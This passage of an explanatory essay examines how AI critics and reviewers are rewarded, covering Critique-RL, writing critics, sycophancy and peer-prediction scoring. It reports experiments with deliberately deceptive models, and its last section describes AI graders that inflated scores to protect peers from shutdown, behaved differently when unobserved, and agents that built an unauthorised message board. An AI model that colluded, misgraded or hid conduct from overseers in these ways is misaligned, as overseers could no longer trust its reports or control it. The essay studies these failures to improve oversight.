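| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoiding technical errors in the review | −0.22 |
| Not overemphasizing minor issues | −0.38 |

Respondents thus thought the AI reviews were better at finding errors but also contained more errors of their own, much as McAleese and colleagues had found with code. Almost half of the committee members who responded thought the AI review had found something a human would have struggled to catch, and a similar share thought it had missed something a human would probably have noticed.

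We can't tell from these ratings whether people preferred the more accurate reviews, because the ratings weren't compared with an independent judgement of each review's criticisms. Biswas and colleagues also tested their system on published papers to which they had added faults, and it found substantially more of these faults than a simpler AI reviewer did. This is good evidence of the system's ability, but participants may still have rated inaccurate reviews highly.

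Authors preferred the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, possibly because only the human reviews included verdicts. Authors at NeurIPS rated favourable reviews higher, so a human review that recommended rejection may have been rated lower than an AI review with the same criticisms. Disappointment can't fully explain the preference, because authors whose papers were accepted also rated the AI reviews as more thorough. Length may also have influenced their ratings, since some respondents complained that the AI reviews were too long and padding raises ratings for coverage.

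*Beyond Imitation* (2026) provides more direct evidence that authors prefer gentler AI reviews. Researchers uploaded their own manuscripts to an AI reviewing system and agreed with 78 per cent of the items on its to-do lists, but only 68 per cent of the weaknesses it named. The more critical they found a review, the less helpful they tended to rate it and the less they wanted to use the system again. Both correlations are weak (−0.29 and −0.31), each accounting for less than a tenth of the variation in the answers.

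The researchers may have been right to reject the other 32 per cent of the weaknesses. A harsh review that misreads a paper is unhelpful, and the correlations don't distinguish harsh reviews that are wrong from harsh reviews that are correct. But a developer who trained the system to maximize repeat use would reward milder reviews whether or not the harsh ones were correct.

Programmers can often test a comment on their code by running the code, so their approval should be a better guide to whether the comment is correct than an author's approval of a comment on a disputed point of method. But a programmer may accept a harmless, pointless change because it is quicker than arguing. The code changes and reactions that Trębacz and colleagues track at OpenAI therefore help show whether people value a reviewer, while a test against confirmed faults is better evidence of its accuracy.

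### Rewarding the improvement instead

A developer can evaluate a critique by measuring what happens to the work, without asking anyone's opinion of the critique. In *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), an actor model answers a mathematical question, a critic model says whether the answer is right and gives advice, and the actor then tries again. Each attempt is checked against an answer key.

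The researchers first tried three rewards based on the actor's second attempt:

- Final result: 1 if the second answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.
- Change: the score of the second answer minus the score of the first.
- Correction: 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, 0.2 for keeping a right answer right, and 0 if the second answer is wrong.

None of these rewards produced a critic that was good at telling right answers from wrong ones. The first two made the critic too conservative, so it encouraged the actor to leave its answers alone. The correction reward made it too aggressive, which led the actor to fix more wrong answers but also put correct ones at risk.

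An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the actor keeps its answer if the critic approves. If the critic objects, the actor repairs a wrong answer 30 per cent of the time and spoils a right one 40 per cent of the time. If the critic thinks an answer has a 45 per cent chance of being right, it should call it wrong. But the final answer will be correct 45 per cent of the time if the critic approves and only 43.5 per cent if it objects, so a reward for the final result favours approval. A reward for the change in score has the same effect, because it only subtracts the first answer's score, which the critic can't influence.

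Under the correction reward, a critic that is 75 per cent sure an answer is right has an expected reward of 0.15 for approving it and 0.165 for objecting, so it earns more by calling a probably correct answer wrong. In both cases, the verdict that earns the most depends on how the actor reacts as well as on whether the answer is right.

Xi and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages. In the first, the critic receives an agreement reward of 1 if its verdict on the original answer matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. In the second, it receives 1 if the actor's revised answer is correct, plus 0.2 if its own verdict was right. A penalty also discourages it from drifting far from the first-stage model.

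The table compares the result with CTRL, Xie and colleagues' method, which rewards a critic only for improvement. The actor and critic both started from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. MATH contains competition problems, GSM8K contains school word problems, and AQuA contains multiple-choice algebra questions.

| | No critic | CTRL | Critique-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct, MATH | 45.7% | 53.9% | 58.4% |
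| Final answers correct, GSM8K | 75.7% | 81.4% | 87.7% |
| Final answers correct, AQuA | 63.4% | 65.0% | 65.8% |
| Critic's verdicts correct, MATH | – | 71.4% | 85.2% |
| Critic's verdicts correct, GSM8K | – | 83.4% | 90.4% |
| Critic's verdicts correct, AQuA | – | 71.7% | 78.1% |

Critique-RL raised the share of correct final answers by an average of 9.0 percentage points over having no critic, but by only 3.9 points over CTRL. The critic's verdicts improved more. On MATH, the share of wrong verdicts fell from 28.6 to 14.8 per cent. Rewarding only improvement in the answers had therefore hidden a considerable weakness in the critic's judgement.

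Further tests on a smaller model suggest that the reward for correct verdicts has to continue into the second stage. When the researchers removed that reward from the second stage, along with the penalty for drifting, the critic's accuracy on MATH fell from 82.8 to 77.7 per cent. Skipping the first stage lowered it only to 79.7 per cent.

### Critics for work without an answer key

Stories and research reports have no answer key, so both the reward for correct verdicts and the measure of improvement need a substitute. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, used a large language model as a judge. It reads the instruction, the first draft, the critique and the revision, and considers whether:

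- the critique names a real and important weakness,
- the writer followed the advice,
- the revision improved the aspect that the critique addressed, and
- the critique and revision stayed faithful to the instruction.

The judge then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, which is the critic's reward. For each draft, the critic writes four critiques and the writing model revises the draft once for each. Training reinforces the critiques that score above the average of the four.

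The researchers also train the writer. A judge that can't see the critique compares each revision with its draft, and the writer learns to prefer a sample of the revisions that won. Advice that suited the old writer may be redundant for the improved one, so the researchers then retrain the critic and repeat the cycle three times.

On WritingBench, a standard test of writing, the original writer scored 72.33. Training with a critic rewarded only for better revisions raised this to 75.63. The combined reward raised it to 75.96, only 0.33 points more, and updating the critic and writer in turn raised it to 76.72. Three students also compared pieces written for 50 prompts, without knowing which system had produced them. By majority vote, they preferred the writer trained in alternating rounds 36 times and the one trained in a single stage 5 times, with 8 ties. They judged only the writing, so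 their votes don't show whether the critic's complaints were true.

### Improvement without a good critique

A writer may improve a draft while disregarding what the critic said. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues measured this by giving the original writer different kinds of feedback and asking for one revision:

| Feedback on the draft | Gain on WritingBench |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| The same general advice for every draft | 1.01 |
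| A critique of a different draft | 0.55 |
| Critic rewarded for how good its critique looks | 1.90 |
| Critic rewarded for a better revision | 2.11 |
| Critic with the combined reward | 2.78 |

A second attempt without any feedback produced nearly half the gain achieved with the critic that was rewarded for better revisions. Drafts improved slightly even after critiques of somebody else's story. Saunders and colleagues had earlier found something similar. Their largest models improved summaries using well-chosen critiques, but picking the best of several revisions made without a critique worked about as well or better.

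Comparing four critiques of the same draft solves part of this problem. If the writer would have gained a point anyway, all four critiques get credit for it, so none gains an advantage. But revisions also vary by chance. A critic that falsely claims a character has no motive may happen to get the best of the four revisions, and a reward based only on the result will then reinforce making that false claim.

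In mathematics, a critic can also earn the full reward for improvement without finding the fault in the actor's first attempt. It could ignore the actor's reasoning, solve the problem itself and tell the actor the answer, which would make the second attempt correct.

The opposite mistake is to penalize a true critique because the recipient can't use it. For one martial-arts story, a large critic proposed coordinated changes to the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax and the ending. A smaller critic asked for a rival and a bigger role for the mentor. The judge rated the larger critic's advice higher, at 9.00 against 8.33, but the writer followed the smaller critic's advice much more closely, with adherence scores of 8.75 for the smaller critic and 3.50 for the larger one.

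Rewarding the simpler advice makes sense if the aim is a better story from this particular writer. The critic trained for the same writer that used it produced the largest gain, 3.63 points, compared with 2.29 for a critic trained for a much smaller model. But this reward also trains a critic to leave out faults that the writer can't fix. A person deciding whether to trust the work needs to know about those faults too, especially if they are the most serious.

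The combined reward should catch many false critiques, because the judge assesses whether the weakness is real, but it depends on the judge's ability to do so correctly. If the critic wrongly calls an ending weak, and the writer replaces it with one the judge rates slightly higher, the judge may conclude that the complaint was valid, that the writer followed it and that the ending improved. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed with the original judge on 77.9 per cent of the pairs of critiques that both ranked without a tie. This makes it less likely that the rankings reflect one judge's quirks, but both judges could make the same mistakes.

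### Recipients without grudges

A model that revises a draft doesn't retaliate against its critic by default. In these experiments, it has no reputation to defend, can't rate the critic and has no later chance to punish it. Rewarding a critic for the model's revision therefore avoids the retaliation that eBay's buyers feared. Retaliation would return in another form if a developer asked the model to rate its critic and trained the model to get its own work approved.

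People can also prefer praise without holding a grudge. Reward models learn from people's choices, and Sharma and colleagues found that both people and these models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. A critic's reward can inherit this preference even if nobody intends it to. CriticGPT's reward model, for example, learned from ratings of ordinary ChatGPT answers as well as ratings of critiques.

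Written instructions can have a similar effect. When Kim, Khalifa and colleagues rewarded critics for the quality of the critique alone, one of the judge's six criteria was constructiveness, and a "purely judgmental, dismissive" critique was supposed to score low. This criterion is reasonable for a writing coach, but it could reduce a critic's reward for saying bluntly and correctly that a draft isn't worth saving.

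Before training, a developer can test for this bias by adding compliments to half of a set of critiques without changing their findings, much as Goldberg and colleagues padded conference reviews. If the reward model scores the flattering versions higher, the critic will probably learn to write them.

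## AI reviewers scored against one another without a reference

A developer can reward a critic for matching experts, for pleasing people or for improving a draft, but each reward needs a judge that can recognise good work. For the hardest AI outputs, such as research proofs, there may be no such judge, and a weak AI model that grades a stronger one may accept a false answer because it is well argued.

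Peer prediction doesn't need a judge, but most of its older rules need simple reports, such as "flawed" or "sound", because an operator can't collect enough data to learn which long texts tend to occur together. A language model removes this obstacle because it can calculate a probability for a whole answer or review. It assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, then multiplies the probabilities of the pieces that actually appear.

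### Rewarding answers that help to predict other answers

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use this ability to score AI models' answers without an answer key:

1. Several models, the participants, answer the same question separately.
2. A program picks one answer as the source and another as the target.
3. Another model, the scorer, estimates the probability of the target answer without seeing the source.
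4. The scorer reads the source and estimates the probability again.
5. The participant that wrote the source earns log Pr(target | source) − log Pr(target).

The program repeats this for every pair of participants and averages the results. The scorer can be much weaker than the participants. Before each estimate, the program also gives the scorer the target writer's answers to three earlier questions. Before the second estimate, it adds the source writer's answers to the same questions.

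Suppose a model asked whether the file-path function is safe can only report the directory-name hole or approve the code. The scorer first gives model B a 0.2 chance of reporting the hole, then raises the estimate to 0.6 after reading model A's explanation of it. A earns log(0.6/0.2), or 1.10, if B reports the hole, and log(0.4/0.8), or −0.69, if B approves the code. If 0.6 is the right estimate, A's explanation earns 0.38 on average.

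If A saw the hole but approved the code, the scorer might lower its estimate for B to 0.15. A would then earn −0.29 if B reported the hole and 0.06 if B approved, an average of −0.15. An answer that leaves the scorer's estimate unchanged earns nothing.

In slides for a talk on the method, Qiu and colleagues use a puzzle to explain why people with better answers should also be better at predicting what others will answer. A circle of radius 1 that rolls once around a circle of radius 3 turns 4 times, but the obvious answer is 3. Someone who knows that it is 4 can easily guess that other people will say 3, but someone who believes 3 has little reason to expect anyone to say 4. An observer who can't do the geometry can therefore tell who knows more by comparing how well each person predicts the other's answer.

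The same reasoning suggests why a weak scorer might be an advantage. Because a weak scorer has to rely on the source, a misleading source harms its prediction more and loses more reward. The source adds little to a strong scorer's prediction, since that scorer can work out the likely answer by itself.

### What the theorems promise

The first theorem assumes that all participants and scorers share the same beliefs about how answers are distributed. Everyone answering honestly is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher average score, though others may give the same one. For example, if every participant swapped "safe" and "unsafe", and the scorer had learned the swap, the participants' answers would predict each other as well as honest answers do.

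The second theorem drops the assumption of shared beliefs. It instead assumes that participants' and scorers' beliefs are drawn independently from one population and differ only by a limited amount. With enough participants and scorers, honesty is then approximately an equilibrium, because a lie designed to exploit one model's peculiar beliefs won't work on a large and varied group.

The number of participants and scorers that the theorem shows to be enough can be very large. Suppose a question has four possible answers, the two limits on variation in beliefs add up to 2, and the operator wants a 95 per cent chance that nobody can gain more than 0.1 by lying. The theorem's formula then gives about 1,500 participants and as many scorers. If an answer can be any plain text of up to 1,023 characters, the formula gives about 1.6 million of each, even with the same limits. A smaller group may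 still work, since the formula gives a sufficient number and not a necessary one, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

Both theorems also assume that a participant's only private information is its own answer. A model that can guess its peers' answers has additional information. If A finds the hole but can predict that B will always miss it, A may earn more by approving the code, like the worker in Prendergast's model who has a hint of the supervisor's opinion.

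Even without such a guess, A earns nothing for reporting a fault that nobody else can see, because the report doesn't help a well-informed scorer predict anyone. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this in the slides. They suggest using a group so large and diverse that no member can be sure of being the only one to know something, but regard this as a heuristic, not a robust solution.

### Repairing a model trained to deceive

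To test the reward in training, Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then tried to restore its accuracy without giving it any correct answers.

The participants were four copies of the original model, Llama-3.1-8B, one of which was instructed to deceive. The scorer had 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as each participant. The questions came from a collection of 37,079 in 85 subjects, including mathematics, medicine and law. For each question, the researchers paired the answers with the highest and lowest peer-prediction scores. They trained the damaged model on 120,000 such pairs to prefer the higher-scoring answer, and used the answer keys only to measure its accuracy.

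The training recovered most of the lost accuracy. It also worked better than training on grades from an AI judge, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

The conditions were favourable, since three of the four participants were honest copies of the same model. Training an undamaged Llama model in the same way had little effect on its accuracy, so the reward seems to have made the damaged model give answers it could already produce. That is useful against deception but wouldn't help a critic find faults it isn't already able to find.

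### Honest answers and correct answers

In other tests, Qiu and colleagues told some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to give false but convincing answers. They compared how well peer-prediction scores and 1-to-10 scores from AI judges separated the two groups. The judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap widened, and still worked when the models answering were more than 100 times as large as the model scoring them.

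The pattern also appeared with a model that had not been told to lie but had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human ratings. This makes the result more relevant to real systems, where deception is unlikely to come from an explicit instruction.

The scores are much less reliable for a single question. When an honest and a deceptive version of the same model answered, the honest one scored higher on 44 to 81 per cent of questions, depending on the models. A small scorer wasn't always better, since one of the best results came from a 7-billion-parameter scorer that assessed participants about a fifth of its size.

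An honest answer can be wrong, so Qiu and colleagues also measured how scores correlated with correctness. The participants had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters:

| Size of scorer or judge, in billions of parameters | 0.135 | 0.36 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| AI judge | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

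With the larger scorers, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. An operator who had the 7-billion-parameter model would do better to have it judge the answers directly. Peer prediction is more attractive when every available judge is far weaker than the models under review.

The correlations are low partly because each answer is either right or wrong. When the researchers averaged the scores for each subject, the correlation with accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. They suspect this variation arises because models' beliefs differ less in scientific subjects. An operator might particularly want to do without an answer key in the humanities, where the scores had almost no relation to accuracy.

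Qiu and colleagues suggest testing several scorers on a few tasks with known answers and choosing the best. This is sensible, but a scorer that does well on those tasks may do badly on work too hard for anyone to check.

### From answers to critiques

All these experiments scored answers to questions, which usually have one right answer, but a bad paper may have ten faults, and two honest critics may each report a different one. In Kim, Yoon and colleagues' study, the AI reviewers usually commented on the same part of a paper as the human critics but made the same objection less than half the time. When two critiques differ in this way, one is little help in predicting the other, so both can earn a low reward even if every criticism is correct.

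Two critiques can also predict each other for reasons unrelated to a paper's faults. A review that only describes the paper's topic makes the technical terms in another review less surprising. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which scored reviews by how well they predicted another review of the same paper, had already dealt with this problem. It used GPT-4 to rewrite the reviews in a standard format, to remove differences in style and leave out mere summary. In one version, the scorer also read the paper's abstract before predicting, so a reviewer would gain little by repeating it.

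They tested the method on 300 papers submitted to ICLR in 2020, when few reviewers used AI. The average score fell when they deleted every other sentence of a review or replaced the whole review with one of a different paper. It also fell when they replaced a human review with one by GPT-4, and fell further when they used the weaker GPT-3.5 instead.

Giving the scorer the abstract helped considerably. Without it, the human review scored 2.9 points higher than GPT-4's on average, but the difference had a standard deviation of 20.5. The differences were roughly normally distributed, which implies that the human review scored higher only about 56 per cent of the time. With the abstract, this rises to about 64 per cent. Such scores are too noisy to judge a single review, but a conference could use them to reward reviewers over many papers.

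Lu and colleagues assumed that human reviews were better than GPT-4's, which was reasonable for the models of the time. Newer AI reviewers often make correct criticisms that no human has made, and this method would give little credit for those. The researchers also didn't study how reviewers might exploit the score.

*Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024) uses a similar measure to compare AI reviewers. It estimates how much information an AI-written review shares with reference reviews of the same paper. The reference reviews don't have to be correct. The benchmark can use new papers and reviews each year, so models are less likely to have seen them in training.

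### Comparing reviewers claim by claim

Breaking critiques into separate claims makes them easier to compare. Jiang and colleagues do this for web pages that a language model is about to summarise. To score a page, their program drafts a summary of the other pages and splits it into short claims. A language model labels each page as supporting, contradicting or not addressing each claim. The program scores these labels with the multi-task rule, and only pages that score above a threshold contribute to the final summary.

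The claims that decide a page's score all come from other pages, so its writer can't choose them. This also prevents a writer from raising the score by filling the page with easy, uncontroversial statements that agree with everyone. In the researchers' tests, the method made summaries more accurate and harder to manipulate than approaches based on majority opinion or a language model's judgement.

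An operator could score AI critiques in the same way. If one critique of the file-path function claims that files in "/safedir_private" pass the check, the program would look for that claim in the other critiques, but most wouldn't mention it. The expected score is proportional to the product of the shares of claims that the two reviewers address, so if each addresses 30 per cent, the score is 9 per cent of what it would be if they addressed everything. A critic also gets no credit for a fault that only it reports, because the fault isn't among the claims drawn from its peers.

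Unlike a web page, an AI reviewer can answer further questions, so the operator could ask each one about every claim. That would solve the problem of silence, but the reviewers would then be judging each other's findings, and a model that missed the hole might reject a correct report of it.

### Mistakes that models share

Agreement between reviewers is good evidence of the truth if they are unlikely to make the same mistake. But AI models that have learned from much of the same text may share mistakes. Jiang and colleagues assume in their proofs that this doesn't happen: they treat two pages' statements about a claim as independent, given whether the claim is true.

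In the file-path example, suppose B and a third model, C, have learned to accept this kind of path check, so both approve the code. If C's approval raises the scorer's estimate that B will approve from 0.8 to 0.9, C earns 0.12, while A loses 0.69 for reporting the real hole. Training on these rewards would teach A to stop mentioning the hole, even though none of the models lied.

Adding more models doesn't correct a mistake they all share. Qiu and colleagues' second theorem guards against differences between models' beliefs, but honest answering can still be an equilibrium when every model holds the same false belief. The theorems are about honesty, and accuracy follows only if the models' honest answers are accurate.

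A Stanford AI Lab post on recent research states that language models are better at predicting other models' outputs than at predicting what is true. If so, models could learn to match their peers more easily than they could learn to find real faults.

Workers who label data for AI training may cheat by consulting the same chatbot. Their answers would then agree, so an ordinary reward for matching answers would favour them. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* investigates whether peer prediction can still discourage such cheating on multiple-choice tasks.

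### When several models deceive

Qiu and colleagues proved their theorems only for the case where one participant deceives and the rest are honest. They also tested groups of four copies of Llama-3.1-8B in which they told one, two or three to deceive.

With a 7-billion-parameter scorer, a single deceiver scored lower than the honest models, but deceivers scored higher once they made up half or more of the group. A scorer with 0.36 billion parameters gave honest models higher scores even when half the group was deceptive, though with three deceivers the results varied by subject. The researchers also compared each participant's score with the one it would have received if it had switched between honesty and deception while the others stayed the same. With the smaller scorer, honesty led to higher scores overall in all three groups.

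These results are encouraging, but each deceiver was told only to give a convincing false answer, not to agree with the others on the same one. Models that coordinated their lies would predict each other's answers much better, so these tests probably understate the danger.

AI reviewers can coordinate without an explicit agreement. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) found that models sometimes protected other models from being shut down without being asked to. In some tests, one model graded another's work and had reason to expect that a low grade would get the other model shut down. The graders sometimes inflated the results, and they tended to be more protective of models that had cooperated with them before. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), some also appeared to grade accurately when they thought people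 were watching and to change the scores when they thought nobody was.

A replication, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size. It found that models protected human colleagues about as much as they protected other AI models, so loyalty to AI in particular doesn't seem to be the cause.

Peer prediction makes such favours less direct, because reviewers don't grade each other and a reviewer that approves everything gives the scorer no useful information. But if several AI reviewers can identify authors who have cooperated in the past, they could approve those authors' work and judge everyone else strictly. Their verdicts would then agree for a reason unrelated to quality, just as reviewers in the theoretical example could agree by looking at the formatting. An operator could hide the authors' identities and past dealings from the reviewers, though a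 model might still recognise another model's style.

The operator also has to stop the reviewers from communicating. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs* cites the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents built an unauthorised message board and helped each other. Reviewers with such a channel could agree on their answers.

Qiu and colleagues suggest including people among the participants, which would make the group more diverse and collusion harder. People may also know about faults that all the models miss. But they would have to be able to judge the work, and the case for peer prediction is strongest when hardly anyone can.
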